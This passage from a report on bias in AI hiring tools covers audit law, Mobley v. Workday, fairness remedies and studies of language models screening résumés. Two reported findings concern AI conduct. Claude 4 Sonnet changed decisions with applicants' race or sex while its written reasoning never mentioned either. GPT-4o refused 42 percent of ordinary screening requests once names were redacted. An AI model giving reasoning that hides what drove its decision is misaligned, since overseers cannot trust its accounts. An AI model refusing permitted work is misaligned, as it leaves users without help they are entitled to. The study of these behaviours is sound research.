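The case for hiring algorithms starts with recruiters' seemingly poor performance. At the Fortune 500 company, the applicants recruiters were most likely to choose were no more likely to be hired than the other interviewees. In the recorded interviews, a recruiter's score for the first answer strongly predicted the scores for the next four, and scores drifted over the day. An algorithm applies the same rule all day and can learn from thousands of outcomes that no individual recruiter has seen.

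An algorithm is also easier to correct than a recruiter. An employer can change the algorithm's label or add an uncertainty bonus, then rerun it on old applications to see who would have been selected. Recruiters' past decisions can't be rerun in this way. Anti-bias training is meant to correct people's decisions, but Li and colleagues note that there is little evidence that it works in real organisations.

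These are good reasons to reject the assumption that human judgment is the safe option, but they don't show that the software employers buy reduces bias. Li and colleagues believe that most commercial hiring algorithms resemble their ordinary model, which cut interviews of black and Hispanic applicants by more than half. Companies that let economists test their hiring may also be unusually careful. The evidence suggests that an algorithm can improve on recruiters in both accuracy and diversity, but whether it does depends on its design.

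### People who follow biased advice

Employers often respond to concerns about biased software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard by asking 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the advice favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time.

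TechRepublic's headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, overstates this. The 90 percent was a maximum, and it came from participants in an online study, not professional recruiters with a job to fill.

Knowing an algorithm's recommendation can also sway experienced screeners. In Cowgill's trial, screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice agreed with it in 60 percent of cases, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. When they knew that the algorithm had recommended an interview, they agreed in 85 percent. Deferring was sensible there because the algorithm was the better judge, but nothing in the screeners' behaviour suggests that they would have noticed a worse algorithm.

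Better AI may make people less careful. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters have less reason to pay attention as AI improves. In the paper's experiment, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, and those with higher-quality AI assessed applications less accurately than those with lower-quality AI.

People who see the software's advice don't always copy it. In the web developer experiment, the AI's scores were low and evaluators lowered their own, but only 8 percent of their ratings were within 5 points of the AI's score. People can therefore weaken a bias, pass it on or add another. To find out which, an employer has to compare decisions made with and without the advice.

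### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using some automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

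The audit must report impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Tools don't have to reach a minimum ratio, and the audit need not cover age or disability. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

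Employers have published few audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, since some may not have used a tool the law covers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

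Even a published impact ratio may be a poor measure of how a tool treats people, because auditors can combine data from several employers that use it. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group. Another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. Neither employer's selection rates differ by sex, but together they select 460 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.30.

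An audit can also miss a gap among the top scorers. For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the top few percent. A median test would have missed the gap in the 2024 web developer experiment, where human evaluators who saw names put men and women in the top half about equally often but put men in the top tenth nearly 8 percentage points more often.

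When a real gap exists, the ratio doesn't identify its cause. An impact ratio of 0.75 could come from biased labels, a proxy feature, or a campaign that attracted more women, many of whom had less experience. The law doesn't require employers to publish how the developers trained the tool or how qualified the applicants were.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such information, but a court may take years to consider whether a tool discriminates. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Mobley alleges discrimination for being black, over 40 and disabled. In *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, Hale (2026) reports the allegation that the software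 blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider his applications. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

The court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue a software supplier when employers had made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that employers let Workday's software do part of their traditional job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a court assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

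In May 2025, the judge preliminarily certified a collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. This allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and had been denied employment recommendations. The group could be very large, because Workday told the court that its customers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Preliminary certification requires only a modest showing that the members are in a similar position, and the judge did not rule on whether the software treated older applicants worse.

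In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, reportedly including some under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it would subject the California company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world".

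None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate, and no later ruling is known to have done so. Mobley's rejections alone can't settle the question. If every application had an independent 5 percent chance of an interview, about one in 170 people who each sent 100 applications would get no interviews. Long runs of rejection should be more common than that, because one person's applications share the same strengths and weaknesses and so aren't independent. Testing the claim requires evidence about many applicants, including what the software recommended and whether people of different ages with similar qualifications got different results.

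In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants allege that Eightfold, a hiring software company, compiles reports that score applicants without giving them the disclosures and the chance to correct errors that consumer-reporting laws require. The plaintiffs don't need to prove bias to win. If they win, applicants could gain access to the scores and data that researchers and other plaintiffs now lack.

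### Disparate impact and the duty to examine data

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less disadvantage.

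Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Research on algorithm design is most relevant to the third step. Li and colleagues estimated hiring rates of 32 percent for their ordinary model and 27 percent for their bonus model, but the two models selected very different shares of black and Hispanic applicants. A plaintiff could present the bonus model as a workable alternative. The employer could answer that a lower hiring rate makes interviews more expensive, or that a version using race would itself be illegal.

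The US government has retreated from this kind of enforcement. An April 2025 executive order required federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Federal officials reportedly argued against enforcing the doctrine in a 2026 memo. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, so orders and memos can't repeal it, and individuals can still sue. But they lose the help of an agency that can investigate an employer and demand its records.

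Some states, by contrast, have tightened their rules. California's rules on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

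Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties apply even if no one has proved harm. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence future inputs, as when a screening tool's results become its next training data. Under strict conditions, it allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

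These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't specify which measure of bias a provider should use or how large a gap is acceptable.

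## Trials of remedies

The EU's AI Act lets providers choose how to reduce bias. They can correct the training data, change how the model learns, adjust its scores or reorder its results. Each method depends on assumptions about where the bias came from.

### Correcting the labels

The simplest correction gives some training examples more weight than others. Suppose a company has records of 100 men and 100 women, and its managers rated 50 of the men and 40 of the women as qualified. If the company believes that 50 of the women were qualified, it can count each woman rated as qualified 1.25 times and each of the other women 0.83 times. The weighted records then contain 50 qualified and 50 unqualified women. Amsterdam reweighted its welfare data in a similar way.

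In 2020, Jiang and Nachum gave a theoretical justification for weighting training records to correct for biased labels. They assumed that people who assign labels try to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the correct ones as the labellers' bias allows. Under this assumption, training on suitably weighted records is equivalent to training on correct labels. The right weights aren't known in advance, so they train a model, measure the gap between groups, adjust the weights and repeat until the gap closes.

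In the example, this assumption holds only if the managers' bias cut every woman's odds of a favourable rating by the same factor, about a third. If the managers instead rated a random fifth of the qualified women as unqualified, the weights will still bring the women's total to 50 but will distribute the correction wrongly between women with strong and weak files.

The method of Adriaensen and colleagues suits this second kind of bias. The designer writes the suspected error into the training as a rule. If *q* is the model's estimate of the chance that a woman is qualified, then under the rule, managers rate her as qualified with probability 0.8*q*. Training adjusts *q* until 0.8*q* matches the ratings. The table shows the results if half of the women have strong files and half have weak ones.

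| | Strong files | Weak files |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are qualified | 75% | 25% |
| Women whom managers rated as qualified | 60% | 20% |
| Estimate after reweighting | 69% | 27% |
| Estimate with the correct error rate, 20% | 75% | 25% |
| Estimate with an assumed error rate of 10% | 67% | 22% |
| Estimate with an assumed error rate of 40% | 100% | 33% |

With an assumed error rate of 40 percent, the model would treat every woman with a strong file as qualified. If the managers had made no mistakes, the true shares would be 60 and 20 percent, and any of these corrections would give women an undeserved advantage, but the company's records would look the same in every case.

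Adriaensen and colleagues also tested their method on real human bias. Their data described 856 students and recorded who had passed an exam. For an earlier study, Lenders and Calders had asked people to predict the results from the students' descriptions, after priming that biased their predictions against male students. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models with the biased predictions as labels and tested them against the real results, using F1, a score that combines precision with the true positive rate.

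Their method did better than either relabelling some students to even out the groups or adjusting a finished model's output to equalise selection rates. When they judged the models by the biased predictions instead of the exam results, the other two methods appeared to do better. A developer without the exam results could therefore have chosen the wrong remedy.

The trial gave the method an advantage, because the researchers knew the error rates from comparing the two labels. The method still didn't do as well as a model trained on the real results. A simpler rule, which assumed that nobody had wrongly predicted a pass, did better than the full rule. This may be because only 149 students had failed, too few to estimate how often people wrongly predicted a pass.

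### Constraints and thresholds

A designer can also leave the labels alone and add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises:

total = error rate + λ × gap between groups

The weight λ determines how much the gap adds to a model's total penalty. Suppose model A makes mistakes about 15 percent of applicants and has a 10-point gap in true positive rates, while model B makes mistakes about 16 percent and has a 2-point gap. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.155 and 0.161, so A is preferred because its total is lower. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.170 and 0.164, so B is preferred. The system requires data on applicants' sex during training but not when it makes decisions. The designer still has to choose which gap to penalise, and in the COMPAS experiments described earlier, standard corrections often reduced one gap by enlarging another.

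A company with a finished model can instead use a different threshold for each group. The screener in the section on measurement selected 40 of 50 qualified men and 28 of 40 qualified women, giving true positive rates of 80 and 70 percent. Suppose the company lowers the women's threshold until the screener selects ten more women, four of them qualified. The women's true positive rate rises to 80 percent, but the screener now makes 159 correct decisions about the 200 applicants instead of 161, and its precision for women falls from 80 to 71 percent. The company also has to hold ten more interviews.

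Lowering the threshold can make decisions more accurate if the labels are wrong. Suppose managers recorded ten other qualified women as unqualified. The screener had already selected two of them, and the lower threshold added three more, who are among the six added women recorded as unqualified. Seven of the ten added women are then qualified, so the decisions became more accurate. But the screener selects only 37 of the 50 women who are really qualified, or 74 percent, while the company's figures show equal rates of 80 percent. The equal rates hide the labelling error, and the company would need a second measure of ability to discover it, just as the researchers who studied the health-risk score needed a measure of illness.

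Separate thresholds may also be illegal. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests, or to alter the results, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer might argue that a résumé score isn't such a test, but it would still risk a claim of intentional discrimination if it rejected a man whose score would have got a woman an interview.

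One reply is that an employer can use group membership to find a problem without using it to decide about individual applicants. It can compare several models, choose one with a smaller gap between groups and similar accuracy, and apply the same threshold to everyone. Redaction and rubric features also treat all applicants alike. Hellman argues that American law permits some uses of race within an algorithm, such as working out which other features predict well for each group. That defence is stronger when race is used to make predictions more accurate than when it is used to add points to equalise results.

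### Re-ranking a list

For rankings, the corresponding remedy is to reorder the list so that each group has its target share near the top. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, described the algorithm that LinkedIn used in its recruiter search. It fills the places from the top down:

1. For place *k*, multiply each group's target share by *k*. Round down to get the group's minimum number in the first *k* places, and round up to get its maximum.
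2. If any groups are below their minimum, choose the highest-scoring remaining person from those groups.
3. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring remaining person from the groups that are below their maximum.
4. Move on to the next place.

If a search finds six men and four women (Gina, Hana, Iris and Jane), the target share for women is 40 percent.

| Place | Order by score | Minimum number of women so far | Order after re-ranking |
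|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adam, 0.95 | 0 | Adam |
| 2 | Ben, 0.93 | 0 | Ben |
| 3 | Carl, 0.91 | 1 | Gina |
| 4 | Dan, 0.90 | 1 | Carl |
| 5 | Gina, 0.88 | 2 | Hana |
| 6 | Ed, 0.86 | 2 | Dan |
| 7 | Frank, 0.84 | 2 | Ed |
| 8 | Hana, 0.80 | 3 | Iris |
| 9 | Iris, 0.78 | 3 | Frank |
| 10 | Jane, 0.75 | 4 | Jane |

A recruiter who reads the first five files will now see two women instead of one. But Dan, with a score of 0.90, has dropped to sixth place, behind Hana with 0.80. This is a fair correction if the model underrates women by about 0.10, but Dan has a reasonable complaint if the scores are accurate.

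The algorithm keeps the original order within each sex. If the model penalises employment gaps, women without gaps will still rank above women with them, and a mother who took five years off may remain at the bottom even if the list represents the sexes proportionally.

With two or three groups, the algorithm can always meet every minimum. With four or more it sometimes fails, because several groups can need the same place in the ranking. A company balancing sex and age together could easily have that many groups, since two sexes and three age bands make six. Geyik and colleagues developed another version that looks several places ahead and always meets the minimums, but its rankings matched the original scores less closely in simulations.

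### LinkedIn's trial and what followed

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing re-ranked results to a randomly chosen half. The target share for each sex was its share among the people who met the recruiter's search criteria. The proportion of searches in which neither sex fell below its minimum rose from 33 to 95 percent. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the algorithm for all users of the tool.

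The trial is strong evidence that re-ranking can change what recruiters see without making them send fewer messages, but weaker evidence that women benefited. The published results give the total number of messages but not how many went to women, and they don't include hires. The main fairness figure would be just as good if recruiters had skipped the women who moved up the list.

LinkedIn chose to correct the results after scoring because the same program can then work with any scoring model and run after other rules have removed people, such as employees of the recruiter's own company. Geyik and colleagues described this correction as a fail-safe that could complement better training data.

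LinkedIn described a broader approach in 2023, which Behzad and colleagues summarise. The company said it looks for the causes of gaps, explores corrections that don't need demographic information, and uses such information cautiously when it seems justified. It also described notices that tell recruiters when a group is under-represented and suggest changes to the search filters. Behzad and colleagues saw no such notices in their searches, and their audit, described earlier, found that the searches didn't meet the 2019 standard.

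### Sharing attention across searches

In the earlier four-person example, no single order gave the men and women exposure in proportion to their relevance. Singh and Joachims proposed in 2018 that systems meet this standard across many rankings rather than in each one. If the system puts the two men first in about 52 percent of searches and the two women first in the rest, the women get 97.5 percent as much exposure as the men, which matches the ratio of their relevance to the men's.

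Varying candidates' ranks between searches works best when there are many similar searches. It doesn't help a woman who appears last in the only search for a job she wants. Frequent changes in rank can also be a disadvantage, since a recruiter who returns the next day may no longer find the same person.

Fair exposure may not produce fair results in the long run either. Behzad and colleagues cite Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated a system that suggests new connections on a social network. Rules that equalised exposure looked fair overall, but over time they left minority groups further behind in network size. Researchers have tested most fair-ranking methods only in simulations or on stored data, so LinkedIn's trial is unusual.

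### Post-training as a remedy

Developers of chat models already try to reduce discrimination through post-training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested the effect of post-training directly, which wasn't possible with audits of different models. They compared ten models before and after post-training, using prompts that stated the sex, race and disability status of invented candidates.

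The changes that Wang and colleagues report imply that, before post-training, the models selected women about 3 percent more often than otherwise identical men, black candidates about 2 percent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates about 3 percent less often than others. After post-training, these gaps widened to about 13, 10 and 8 percent, respectively.

Some of this increase may come from the models becoming better at the task. Before post-training, they hardly responded to qualifications, and a model that answers almost at random can't show much preference for anyone. The weights they gave to qualifications rose by 235 to 352 percent, but the advantages for women and black candidates grew by about 400 percent, so the models becoming more responsive overall doesn't seem to explain all of the change. The comparison supports the suggestion that post-training produced the recent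 preference for these candidates, although it doesn't explain GPT-3.5's opposite preference.

To find out why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined safety training data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Examples containing arguments for equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender and 40 percent rarer than for race. This shortage could plausibly explain the result, but they didn't test the explanation by retraining the model with more such examples.

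### Telling a model to be fair

An employer that uses a closed model can't retrain it, but can add an instruction such as "do not discriminate". In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

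The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of black over white candidates and women over men.

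The gap remained about as large after the researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description that praised diversity and might have explained the gap's direction. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

The 12-point gap is a maximum, not a typical result. Gao and colleagues also gave 14 models each company's name and location, but no description of its culture, and the largest racial gap was 3 points. Together the studies suggest that employers should test the exact prompt they plan to use, because results from a simpler one may not carry over.

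Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared a prompt instruction with removing names in Japan. They converted 60 American résumés into a standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the applicants from 1 to 10. Women received 0.16 points more on average. When the prompt told the models to ignore names and sex completely, the difference was 0.14 points, and chance could explain the change.

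Automatic name removal eliminated almost all of the gap in the four models that the researchers could analyse. Removing the names guaranteed this result, as in the admissions experiment, but real résumés contain other signals of sex. In the same trial, GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests in which a placeholder for a private person replaced the name, so a tool that removes names can stop the screening model from working.

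Other studies from 2026 also give little support for using instructions to reduce bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), neither asking a model to explain its reasoning nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced the gap between men and women. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues found that asking for explanations may even increase bias. They wrote 4,000 variants of 100 anonymous résumés for Singapore, changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work to suggest different ethnic groups and sexes. These details affected the models' decisions even without names.

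An instruction that reduces bias in one model may increase it in another. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some combinations of model and job advertisement favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, while others disadvantaged them when it used culturally coded language about fitting in. Telling every model to give minority candidates more credit would reduce the second bias and worsen the first.

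### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave a model invented texts about people with white-coded and black-coded names, averaged the lists for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, after some scaling, is a direction **u** along which the two groups differ. They then changed each list **v** as follows:

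**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

The term **v** · **u** measures how far the list lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the groups' averages. If white-coded texts average 3 on this scale and black-coded texts average 1, the midpoint is 2, so the edit moves an applicant at 2.8 to 2 and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers repeated this for sex, at every layer and for every part of the text. In early tests they set the value to zero instead of the midpoint, but some models then failed to give usable answers.

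The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the signal was membership in a historically black university's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. The edit lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 points for a fourth, Gemma-3 12B.

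This edit requires access to a model's internal numbers, which most employers that rent a closed model don't have. The trial used computing résumés, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and covered only black and white candidates and two sexes. The edit acts only on signals of group membership, so other penalties, such as one for employment gaps, remain.

Other ways of editing models have had mixed results. Nguyen and Tan, cited by Karvonen and Marks, cut racial bias in two small models by about half, but the edit didn't transfer well to differently worded prompts. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal numbers into features that people can interpret. Switching off the features for race had no effect on the models' output in three of five medical tasks. The features that researchers recognise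 as "race" may therefore not be the ones that affect a decision.

Bias can also remain inside a model whose answers look fair. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction in models' internal representations that tracks a person's expertise, and moving applicants along it changed how often the models selected them for hiring. The study also found that tests of models' answers often understate the differences between groups in these representations. This may be why a model can pass a test with a simple prompt but show a gap between groups when the prompt changes.
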